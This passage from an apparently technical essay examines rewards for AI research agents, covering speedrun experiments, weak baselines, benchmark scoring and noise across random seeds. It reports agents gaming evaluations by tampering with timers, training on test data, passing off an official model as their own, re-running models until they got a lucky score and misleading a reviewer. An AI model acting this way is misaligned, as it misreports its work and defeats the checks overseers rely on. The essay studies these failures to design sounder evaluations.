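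The speedrun's maintainer also reviewed the two best agents' work and judged about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's fit to merge. GPT-5.5 had studied its own timing logs and rewritten the code that feeds data to the GPUs, which the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch. He rejected another of its changes, which stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings.

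Earlier versions of the task also let agents try to cheat more directly. METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents couldn't edit, and added a check that the model was untrained when the timer started.

### Prime Intellect's runs on the optimizer track

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two agents worked on the optimizer track for two weeks in May. They carried out about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex, running GPT-5.5, in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. Prime Intellect sells computing power and is developing tools for automated research, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents can use GPU time to make discoveries.

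The agents depended heavily on other people's work. A central part of the winning recipe was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had published. Claude found it only after a restart. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. The staff also intervened about 100 times. Most of these interventions were progress checks, but some enforced the rules, moved an agent off a method it was stuck on, or restarted an agent that had stopped.

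In August the company published a much larger comparison. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, it ran 18 models in 153 runs, each with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. It reported each model's best result as the share of the gap to the human record that the model had closed:

share closed = (3,290 − steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

This formula is the closed fraction with a human result in place of the optimum. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, so it closed 564/690, or 81.7%, of the gap. The figures below come from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, with the 24-hour shares calculated with the same formula.

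| Model | Best result (steps) | Share closed | Share closed at 24 hours | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 40.6% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 35.5% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (best set-up) | 2,930 | 52.2% | 23.9% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 15.9% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 18.8% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 1.1 |

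Both ends of the scale are uncertain. The competition had not yet accepted the claimed 2,600-step "human record", and a later record would lower every model's share. The competition had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test. Using 3,250 would cut GPT-5.5's share from 8.1% to 2.5% but barely change Fable 5's, which would be 80.6%.

The runs in the final results also differ greatly in length. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising after about a day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that stage, while Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35. This variation is too small to explain the difference between the top and the bottom of the table.

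GPT-5.5 was used in both experiments. It got training down to 2,950 steps in May, when it had internet access and could read other contestants' submissions, but only to 3,234 in August, when it could not. The May agents also had more time and some human help, so internet access may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the May record doesn't measure what the model could discover alone.

In the August runs, most models found similar ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The best models tested those ideas more carefully by re-running borderline results, returning to failed ideas when the rest of the recipe changed, and removing components that had stopped helping. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its code. The company also sees the speedrun as a way to train such agents. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, describes a positive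 reward for beating the last record.

### Do the discoveries work in larger models?

Muon is the strongest evidence that speedrun gains can carry over to larger models. According to METR, developers went on to use it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both far larger than anything in the speedrun. Hans Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the speedrun's gains look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger at the smaller size. Most progress on the medium track also came from carrying over changes from the small one. So the typical improvement works at more than one model size, at least over this twelvefold range, which stops well short of models with 100 billion parameters or more.

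Other improvements depend on the set-up. One record in 2025 came partly from changing the number of certain adjustable scalars from 64 to 56 or 72, which seems to have suited the way eight GPUs divide memory. Its author estimates that this change saved 1.5 seconds, and that a new component letting each token draw directly on the previous one saved the same amount. A reward based on time would treat the two as equal, although only the second changes how the model processes text. Gundlach reports that Jordan expects some of the speedrun's innovations not to scale.

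The speedrun can also rule out methods that would help in a longer run. *modded nanoGPT WR* describes several optimizers that keep a slowly changing average of past training and need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, by which time the speedrun is over. One of them, AdEMAMix, averages over tens of thousands of steps. The team also tried starting with short sequences and lengthening them in stages. This made individual steps faster, but PyTorch had to recompile the code at each stage, which took more time than the method saved, though the recompiling would hardly matter in a training run that lasts for weeks.

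These rejections matter because, as METR notes, the biggest efficiency gains in the history of language models came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer. Gundlach finds no clear example of such an innovation in the speedrun. The fixed dataset also rules out gains from better training data, and pretraining is only one part of building a modern model.

Speedrun contestants work on the same things as pretraining researchers, including architectures, optimizers and kernels, and find out within minutes whether an idea works. The speedrun has produced at least one discovery of lasting value, and most of its gains survive a moderate increase in model size. This makes it good for generating candidate methods but poor for choosing among them, since even Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that the methods its agents find would be used in real model training.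 A developer who rewarded an agent for speedrun times could also require each change to work at a second model size. This would catch many of the narrow tricks, but it would not recover a method that the short run had already rejected.

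## Beating a baseline, and what happens when the baseline is weak

The speedrun gives every contestant the same demanding baseline, the current record. In most machine learning research, the researcher instead picks an older method to compare with the new one, runs both and reports the difference. An agent rewarded for that difference can increase it by improving the new method or by doing a poor job on the old one.

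### Turning a comparison into a reward

Let s be the new method's score, b the baseline's score and o the optimum. The simplest reward is the raw difference, s − b. A win-or-loss reward pays 1 if s exceeds b by a chosen margin and 0 otherwise. In this notation, the closed fraction is (s − b) / (o − b). Suppose an agent's method scores 80 on a test where the optimum is 100:

| Baseline | Raw difference | Win with no margin? | Closed fraction |
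|---|---|---|---|
| 70, untuned | 10 | Yes | 10/30 = 33% |
| 79, tuned | 1 | Yes | 1/21 = 5% |

The method is equally good in both rows. With no required margin, the agent gets the same win-or-loss reward in both. With a required margin of 2 points, it wins against the untuned baseline but loses against the tuned one.

The closed fraction lets a designer average results across tasks with different scales, and it gives more credit for a point gained when little room remains. But it also rewards an agent for neglecting the baseline. Suppose the tuned baseline scores 79 and the agent's method scores 80. Improving the method to 81 raises the closed fraction from 4.8% to 9.5%. Letting the baseline slip to 78 instead raises it to 9.1%, without any research.

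### Who runs the baseline

A baseline can be weak because nobody tuned its *hyperparameters*, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. A well-tuned baseline can still be weak if it is outdated or has a smaller network, less training data or fewer attempts per question than the new method. The slow reference code in KernelBench was a weak baseline. Similarly, a defence against adversarial prompts looks strong if the attacker is weak.

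If the agent runs the baseline itself, the baseline score b can differ between rollouts. Suppose one rollout produces a method that scores 80 and carefully tunes the baseline to 79, for a difference of 1. Another produces a worse method, which scores 76, but runs the baseline at its default settings, where it scores 60. The difference is now 16, so a policy gradient reinforces the second rollout, including the decision not to tune the baseline. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because tuning the baseline uses up experiments and lowers the reward, so rollouts that skip it tend to earn higher rewards. In a search with a fixed model, an untuned baseline would put the wrong method at the top of the leaderboard, but it wouldn't train the model to neglect baselines.

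If the environment measures the baseline once and stores the number, the agent gains nothing by neglecting it. The baseline may still be weak, but that is the designer's mistake, and training does not make it worse.

### What human researchers did under a similar incentive

Human researchers usually run their own baselines, and journals and conferences favour new methods that beat them. Several groups have since retested the old methods under fairer conditions.

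Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared three designs for recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time. The designs were the LSTM, from 1997, and the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, both from 2016. An automated search using reinforcement learning had picked NAS from thousands of candidates, so NAS was a product of outcome rewards. The researchers tuned all three designs with the same automatic tuner. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters.

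| Design | Best earlier result | After tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Melis and colleagues consider a gap of 1.0 statistically robust, so its lead over NAS is small but probably real. On a second dataset, Wikitext-2, the LSTM led NAS by 3.9, and they suspect that the automated search had overfitted NAS to the Penn Treebank. They cannot rule out that their set-up favours LSTMs, but they think it more likely that the Highway Network improved least because its inventors had already tuned it more. Melis and colleagues call this extra tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development". A researcher who spends months getting a new method to work tunes it along the way, but may spend only an afternoon tuning the baseline.

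Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or articles, suffered from poorly chosen baselines as well as poorly tuned ones. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach collected 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce seven. They kept the neural methods' published settings and tried 35 settings for each simple alternative. Simple methods often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a neural method whose inventors hadn't included that baseline. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also explain that if the first neural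 method beats only a poor baseline, and researchers compare later neural methods only with earlier ones, each paper can report progress while every method remains worse than a well-tuned simple one.

Copying baseline numbers from earlier papers has the same effect. Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same class close together, and papers often claimed to have doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a 2006 training objective. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) traced some of the low numbers for old methods to a 2016 paper whose code used only a fraction of the available image pairs. Later papers kept citing those numbers. One widely cited method also used a stronger network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7% on a standard test and the competitors' network scored 41.1%, so much of the gain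 probably came from the network. Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and 50 rounds of tuning, then averaged ten training runs. By the most familiar accuracy measure, the contrastive loss was the best method on one of three datasets and within four points of the best on the other two.

The largest exaggerations come from work on fluid equations. Standard numerical solvers can trade accuracy for speed by using a coarser grid. Yet researchers often compared the speed of a fast, rough neural network with that of the slow, precise solver that had produced its training data, instead of running the same solver on a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, consider a comparison fair if it uses an efficient standard solver and matches the two methods on either accuracy or running time. Of 76 papers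 that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 failed to meet at least one of these conditions. McGreivy and Hakim redid ten of the comparisons, and the standard solver performed better in seven. One claimed 24-fold speedup became a tenfold slowdown, and another claimed speedup of up to 1,000-fold fell to sevenfold.

Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements. If an agent's reward grew with its margin over the baseline, the largest rewards would therefore go disproportionately to unfair comparisons.

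None of these studies separates the incentive from other causes. McGreivy and Hakim also blame a lack of expertise, since even specialists find it hard to predict which numerical solver will be fastest. They chose mostly highly cited papers on simple problems for their ten replications, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. Still, honest mistakes alone should sometimes make a baseline too strong or a new method too weak, whereas the corrections in these studies mostly favour the old methods. Researchers have more reason to look for an error when their new method loses than when the baseline does.

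### Claimed gains from reinforcement learning

Similar problems affect the evidence that training on checkable rewards improves language models. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 83% of the time. A comparison that gives the trained model eight attempts and the base model one would therefore show a gain of 63 percentage points even if training had changed nothing.

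Tu and colleagues found such mismatches in published work and also re-measured seven trained models under common settings, averaging 32 single attempts per question. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9% and STILL-3-1.5B from 39.3% to 31.5%, while DAPO-Qwen-32B rose slightly from 50.0% to 51.6%. Across 14 comparisons, the reported score was too high in eight and too low in six, so loose measurement does not always raise the new model's score. The re-measurements don't give the true size of any gain because they cover only the trained models, not their baselines, but they show that the choice of settings can change a score by as much as many claimed gains. Earlier in 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues had reported that several prominent gains shrank or disappeared under matched conditions.

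A baseline can also look weak because it leaves questions unanswered. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492, while a version trained with reinforcement learning to reason left only 63 unanswered. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A reward that counts correct answers and ignores wrong ones would credit the trained model with an improvement because it guessed more often.

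Training data can also give a model a hidden advantage. Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem in MATH-500, an older test. The model still gave the right final answer 58% of the time, but it never did so on AIME 2025, a newer test. It had probably seen the older problems in training, so a later gain on them may come from better recall.

### How research-agent benchmarks choose a reference

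Benchmarks for research agents usually set the baseline in advance. RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research tasks, compares agents with human experts. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses developers' officially released models as the baseline.

PostTrainBench tests *post-training*, which turns a base model that merely continues text into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The benchmark combines four base models with seven tests, including mathematics, function calling (writing correct calls to software tools) and creative writing. The lower reference is the untrained base model, and the upper one is the developer's own instruction-tuned version. Each test i has a weight

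w_i = 1 / (instruct_i − base_i)

which the benchmark then rescales so that the weights add up to 1. With these weights, the share of the gap that an agent closes in the overall score equals the plain average of its closed fractions on the seven tests. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official ones:

(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 36%

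The average hides a wide range, from 89% of the gap on function calling to 9% on creative writing.

The lower reference is weak, which inflates some of these figures. GPQA is a multiple-choice science test on which random guessing gets 25%. The base models averaged 8.5%, largely because they often failed to answer in the required format, and the official models averaged 36.2%. A model that guessed at random in the right format would therefore close 60% of the gap. Opus 4.6's models scored 25.5%, which closes 61% of the gap, or about 4% if the gap is measured from chance.

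Rank and colleagues kept the prompts fixed so that agents could improve the score only through training, which is a sound reason to test the base models this way. They also report that a different prompt, which includes a few solved examples, raises the base score from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. Measured from that higher score, the best agent closes only 15% of the gap.

Newer agents do much better, but the choice of baseline still matters. On Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 4.5% for the base model and 44.8% for the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore closes 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version. With solved examples in the prompt, the base model reaches about 28.6% under the same weights. Using that score as the baseline would reduce the share to about 48%.

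A model can also score above the upper reference. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version, so it closed more than 100% of the gap. Google used far more computing power but was building a general assistant, while the agent trained its model for a single test. The score doesn't measure what the agent's model lost on other tasks.

Fixing the references stopped agents from gaining by neglecting the baseline, but some found other ways to cheat. Rank and colleagues' automated judge flagged 23 cases of training on test material or using a forbidden model, 12 of them by Opus 4.6. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work, which would have closed the whole gap. A flagged run receives the base model's score, which an agent also gets for doing nothing. If the judge misses a fraction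 m of such substitutions, submitting the official model closes a fraction m of the gap on average. An agent that can honestly close 36% of the gap would therefore gain from the substitution whenever m exceeds 0.36, and an agent whose training has failed would gain from any chance of escaping detection. Scoring flagged runs below the base model would reduce the expected gain from substitution.

PostTrainBench scores fixed models, so these incentives have not shaped the agents' weights. That may change, because *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates many post-training tasks to collect rollouts for training agents.

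### When a weak baseline does no harm

Much of this worry does not apply if b is fixed and every method runs under the same conditions. Even a very weak baseline then gives the correct ranking, because both s − b and the closed fraction rise with s. In GRPO the baseline has almost no effect. Subtracting b shifts every reward in a group equally and dividing by o − b rescales them equally, and the advantage formula removes both changes. Methods that score 72, 76 and 80 get the same advantages against a baseline of 60 as against one of 70.

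With a win-or-loss reward, once every rollout beats a weak baseline, all of them earn 1 and the model stops learning. A weak baseline can also distort comparisons between tasks. An agent that is allowed to choose its own task will score highest on tasks with weak baselines, and an average over many tasks will mix real progress with easy wins.

Keeping everything else the same is also hard. In metric learning, many papers cited the same low numbers for the old methods, so the baseline was more or less fixed. The ranking of new methods was still unreliable because papers tested them with different networks and training settings. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the winner is worth adopting, because the best of ten new methods may still be worse than the one a developer already uses.

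### Making the baseline stronger

The most direct fix is to tune the baseline as much as the new method. An environment can count the experiments an agent runs on its own method and run the same number on the baseline. This takes a lot of compute, since Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials to tune one LSTM. Equal counts may also be unfair if one method has more settings to tune or takes longer to train.

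Tuning can't rescue an outdated method, so a designer can use several references and reward only the improvement over the best:

reward = s − max(b_1, …, b_k)

If a new method has to beat the best of several baselines, one strong baseline is enough, even if the others are poor. McGreivy and Hakim similarly recommend trying several standard solvers and comparing with the most efficient. They also want experts in each science to set challenge problems with a standard baseline, which would take the choice away from people who benefit from a weak one. Someone would still have to replace the standard baseline when a better method appears.

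A designer could also reward a second agent for every point it adds to the baseline's score. The second agent would search for the settings that the first has a reason to overlook. But the designer would have to define what counts as the baseline, because a second agent free to change anything could copy the new method and reduce the difference to zero. The second agent could also cheat to raise its score, so its runs would need the same checks as the first agent's, and the cost of experiments could double.

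## Random seeds and noise in experimental rewards

A well-tuned baseline can still lose to a method that is no better, because two runs of the same training code rarely give the same score. A reward for improvements will therefore sometimes go to a lucky run. How often this happens depends on how noisy the score is and how many tries the agent gets.

### Where the variation comes from

Training code sets a network's initial weights at random and shuffles the training data. A *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, and a different seed gives a slightly different model. Even two runs with the same seed can produce different models, because a GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change between runs, and the order slightly affects the rounding. Over a long training run, these rounding differences grow enough to change the final score.

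Evaluation adds more noise. A test has a limited number of questions, and another set of equally hard ones would give a different score. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. If another model grades the answers, its grades can vary too.

An agent that submits the same model twice redraws only part of this noise. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of another 100. Its expected score is 50%. With a fresh set of 200 similar questions, the score would typically move by √(0.5 · 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points. If the questions stay the same, it moves by only √(0.9 · 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 points. The agent can exploit this smaller variation by resubmitting. The error from the choice of questions stays the same, although over a long search the agent can gradually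 fit its methods to those questions.

### How large the noise is

If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of

σ / √n

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs, so researchers have often reported only a few.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues split runs of one algorithm into two groups that differed only in their seeds. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of data for training and testing often affected results more than the initial weights did. Varying only the initialization seed can therefore make a result look more certain than it is.

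Small tests of reasoning are still noisy. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, trained language models on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. They sampled 16 answers per question and repeated the measurement with five seeds. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent:

| Reward used in training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
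|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 12.7 ± 0.9 | 44.4 ± 2.2 | 52.0 ± 0.4 |
| Rule-based checker | 29.2 ± 2.5 | 62.8 ± 1.9 | 78.9 ± 0.5 |
| Language-model judge | 16.8 ± 2.1 | 50.2 ± 1.8 | 62.5 ± 1.0 |
| Checker, corrected for errors | 31.0 ± 1.5 | 65.7 ± 1.4 | 81.6 ± 0.4 |

The corrected reward beats the plain checker by 1.8 points on AIME 2024 and 2.7 points on MATH-500. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five seeds, these differences have standard errors of 1.3 and 0.3 points. The AIME 2024 difference could then easily be luck, while the MATH-500 difference is about nine standard errors from zero. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so with one answer per problem, a score of 30% would have a standard error of about 8 points.

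Language-model loss varies much less from run to run, but the improvements are also tiny. In the NanoGPT speedrun, *modded nanoGPT WR*, a student project, ran the main versions of its code ten or eleven times and found standard deviations (σ) between 0.0009 and 0.0015, at a loss of about 3.28. The team screened each idea with a single run and usually ran the ones that passed eight times. With eight runs of each version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of σ/2, so the team treated any effect smaller than about one σ as undetectable.

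### The best of many attempts

A search usually reports its best result, which makes the noise matter more. If k methods are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise, the expected best score is

E[best of k] = μ + m_k · σ

where μ is their true quality and m_k grows slowly with k. It is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.54 for ten, about 2.6 for 150 and 3.24 for a thousand. So if 150 equally good methods each get one score with a noise of one point, the winner will appear to be about 2.6 points better than it is.

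In a real search some methods are better than others, which leaves less of the winner's lead to luck. Suppose the true quality of 150 methods also follows a normal distribution:

| Standard deviation of true quality | Noise | Winner's score above average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

Search can thus find a better method even when the measured improvement is too large. Search works badly when the methods differ by less than the noise, which is common late in a search, after the agent has found the large improvements.

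Picking the best score also favours methods whose results vary more. When the student team lengthened training sequences in stages, the spread of its final losses rose from 0.0014 to 0.0023, although the team thought it might have done too few runs to be sure. If both figures are right, the best of ten runs would be about 0.0035 below average with the staged method and 0.0022 below average without it, so the staged method could win even if its average loss were slightly higher.

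The closed fraction magnifies noise because it divides by the remaining gap. On 200 questions, a model that scores 90% has a standard error of 2.1 points. With a baseline of 90% and an optimum of 100%, the standard error of the closed fraction is 21 points.

### The speedrun's acceptance rule

In its August experiment on the speedrun's optimizer track, Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss of eight runs was below 3.27859, slightly under the official target of 3.28. The company chose this margin so that a method would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck alone.

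These numbers imply how much a single run varies. A normally distributed value falls more than 3.09 standard errors below its mean one time in a thousand. For a method whose true loss is exactly 3.28:

3.28 − 3.27859 = 0.00141 = 3.09 · σ / √8

σ = 0.00141 · √8 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013

This is within the range that the student team measured on the timed track.

The eight seeds are fixed. If the agent could choose them, it might run 80 seeds and submit the best eight. Their average loss would be about 1.7 standard deviations, or 0.0022, below the true loss, so a method that only just reached 3.28 would appear to score 3.2778 and pass easily. Fixing the number of runs also prevents an agent from adding runs until the average looks good enough. Prime Intellect introduced its constraints partly because models in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

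The rule doesn't prevent every lucky record. An agent that tests a thousand different methods, each with a true loss of 3.28, should expect about one to pass. The margin also rejects some methods that reach the target. A method with a true loss of 3.2795 would pass only about 2% of the time.

A record can also meet the rule without showing how much its new idea helped. *modded nanoGPT WR* reports a loss improvement of 0.00076 over the existing record code and a p-value of about 0.0014. That p-value fits a test of the new loss against 3.28, the test the rule requires. The improvement over the existing code is only 1.3 standard errors. The better evidence for the new attention mechanism comes from training both versions for 1,410 steps, where the mechanism lowered the loss by 0.0045, about ten standard errors.

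Prime Intellect gave its agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agents measured the noise themselves. In 42 runs they also found that repeating the same seed gives a slightly different loss. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several models began comparing methods on a shared seed, which can reveal smaller differences with the same compute. The runs in which agents measured the noise were concentrated near the top of the results, though this may be because stronger models are more likely both to measure the noise and to get good results.

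### Agents that try their luck

Other agents used the noise to raise their scores. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 search for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

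Choosing the best of several trained models is normal if the model is the product and the developer uses separate data for the final test. Here the researchers wanted a method that others could use, and the scores came from what was supposed to be the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had in effect turned it into a validation set. Training with many seeds is legitimate if the method uses all the resulting models. One of the agents' better methods averaged the predictions of 16 models trained with different seeds, which anybody can repeat without seeing a test score.

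In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, luck-seeking took a simpler form, re-running an unchanged model. This accounted for 26 of the 39 confirmed cheating cases among 1,601 methods. Ten cases involved imitating a benchmark's format in the training data, and eight involved trying to mislead the reviewer that approved methods, with some cases counted more than once. Re-running put one method in its leaderboard's top three, though the researchers didn't report it as a winner. Neither of the other tricks put a method in the top three.

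One agent called re-running "the rational move", which was reasonable given the leaderboard. If rescoring moves a result by 2.1 points, as in the example of 200 questions, the best of ten submissions will be about 3.2 points too high on average, and the agent can get that gain without a new idea. Claude Code took a similar view of seeds in Prime Intellect's May experiment. According to a summary of its log, it judged that trying another seed at 3,025 steps was a "lottery". The speedrun's noise rule then blocked the result.

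### What noise does to training

The effect of noise in an agent's training reward depends on whether the agent's actions influence that noise. Suppose a rollout's reward is q + ε, where q is the true quality of its method and ε is noise that averages zero whatever the agent does. Lucky rollouts get too much credit and unlucky ones too little, but these errors cancel over many rollouts, so the policy gradient still points in the right direction on average.

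It becomes less reliable, though, so training needs more rollouts. If true quality varies between rollouts with standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation σ, getting an equally reliable update takes roughly

(s² + σ²) / s²

times as many. That is twice as many when the noise equals the real variation, and ten times as many when it is three times as large. For a pass-or-fail reward that errs at fixed rates, the corresponding factor is roughly 1/J², where J is one minus the two error rates. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is 0.7 and training needs about twice as many rollouts.

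The errors no longer cancel if the agent can select among noisy results. Suppose one rollout improves a method by one point and tests it once. Another leaves the method unchanged, tests it ten times with noise that has a standard deviation of one point, and reports the best score. The expected reported gain is 1 point for the first rollout and 1.54 points for the second, so training would on average reinforce re-running over research. Adding more rollouts would make training favor re-running more consistently.

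The same thing can happen when a checker's errors depend on what the model writes. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers instead. In one mathematics dataset, more than 38% of the answers that a checker had marked wrong were correct, and the checker had often rejected them because they were in an unexpected format. A model can learn to write the stock phrase, or to avoid formats the checker rejects, without getting better at mathematics.

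Cai and colleagues found in experiments that training on a bad enough reward can make a model worse. Training Llama-3.2-3B on a language-model judge's verdicts lowered its average over six mathematics tests from 12.6% to 8.7%, while training it on a rule-based checker raised the average to 15.9%. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they made a checker wrongly accept 20% of bad answers and wrongly reject either 5% or 45% of good ones, depending on the format. J was positive in both cases, at 0.75 and 0.35, so the simple theory predicts slow progress, but the average fell from 20.3% to 17.6%.

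They also tested two corrections for checker errors. The first replaces the observed reward R with

(R − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are again the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The correction has to come after GRPO normalizes the rewards, because the normalization would cancel it. It also magnifies noise when J is small. If both error rates are 0.4, the two rewards become 3 and −2.

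The second correction needs only ρ⁻. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ⁻ and rejected ones a weight of ρ⁻ − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the same example. Correct answers then get an average weight of zero and wrong ones an average of −0.7, so training shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones. To estimate ρ⁻ during training, Cai and colleagues used a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

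With the format-dependent checker, the first correction raised the average score to 31.2% and the second to 31.9%. Both corrections worked even though they assume constant error rates, which was false here. They would help much less against an agent that re-runs its experiments until it gets a good score, because the error rate rises as the agent learns to do this.

### The price of a more reliable score

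The obvious remedy is to run every method several times, which is expensive. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, a training run took about 1.4 GPU-hours on average. Testing 150 methods once at that price takes 210 GPU-hours, and testing each eight times takes 1,680. If single scores have a noise of one point, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Procedure | Total runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
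| Run each of 150 methods once | 150 | With equal methods, the winner looks 2.6 points too good |
| Then run the winner eight more times with new seeds | 158 | The new average is unbiased, but a better method may have lost by chance |
| Run the top ten eight more times, then the new winner eight times again | 238 | The choice is better and the final average is unbiased |
| Run all 150 methods eight times | 1,200 | The winner looks up to 0.9 points too good |

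Re-running only the winner takes 5% more compute and removes the exaggeration, provided the evaluator ignores the original score and nobody picks among the new runs. Chen and colleagues followed a similar principle with different tests. They chose among the leading methods using a benchmark hidden from the agents, then measured the chosen method with an automated audit that had played no part in the choice.

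Screening each idea with one run saves computing time but discards some good ideas. An idea that improves the true score by half the standard deviation between seeds will look worse than a precisely measured baseline in 31% of single runs. The stronger models in Prime Intellect's August experiment tested borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. The weaker models abandoned whole families of methods after a single seed.

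Comparing two methods takes fewer runs when they share seeds and the seeds affect both in similar ways. If the methods' scores have a correlation of 0.9 across seeds, comparing them on the same seeds is as precise as using ten times as many runs with unrelated seeds. The correlation is probably lower when the methods differ in architecture or in the order of the data.

For training, the money may be better spent on testing more rollouts than on repeating each evaluation. Suppose true quality and noise have equal standard deviations, and generating a rollout costs much less than testing it. By the formula above, eight rollouts tested once are as informative as four noiseless ones, while four rollouts tested twice are only as informative as 2.7. Repeated tests make more sense when rollouts are expensive. This argument applies only if the agent can't select among the results.

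An evaluator could discourage luck-seeking by choosing the seeds itself and scoring a resubmitted method by the average of all its results, so that re-running brings no expected gain. It would have to recognize near-copies, since an agent could otherwise change a setting slightly and call the method new. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of search. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still cheated.

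A competition can also require a minimum improvement. *record submissions*, a guide to OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, requires a new record to lower the loss by at least 0.005 nats and to show statistical significance at p < 0.01. Each training run can take ten minutes on eight H100s, so ten runs can use more than 13 GPU-hours. A threshold as high as 0.005 nats makes lucky records rare, but it also excludes small, real improvements. The student team's attention mechanism, which lowered the speedrun's loss by 0.0045 nats at an equal number of steps, would have narrowly missed the threshold.

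## The cost, delay and credit assignment of rewards that need experiments

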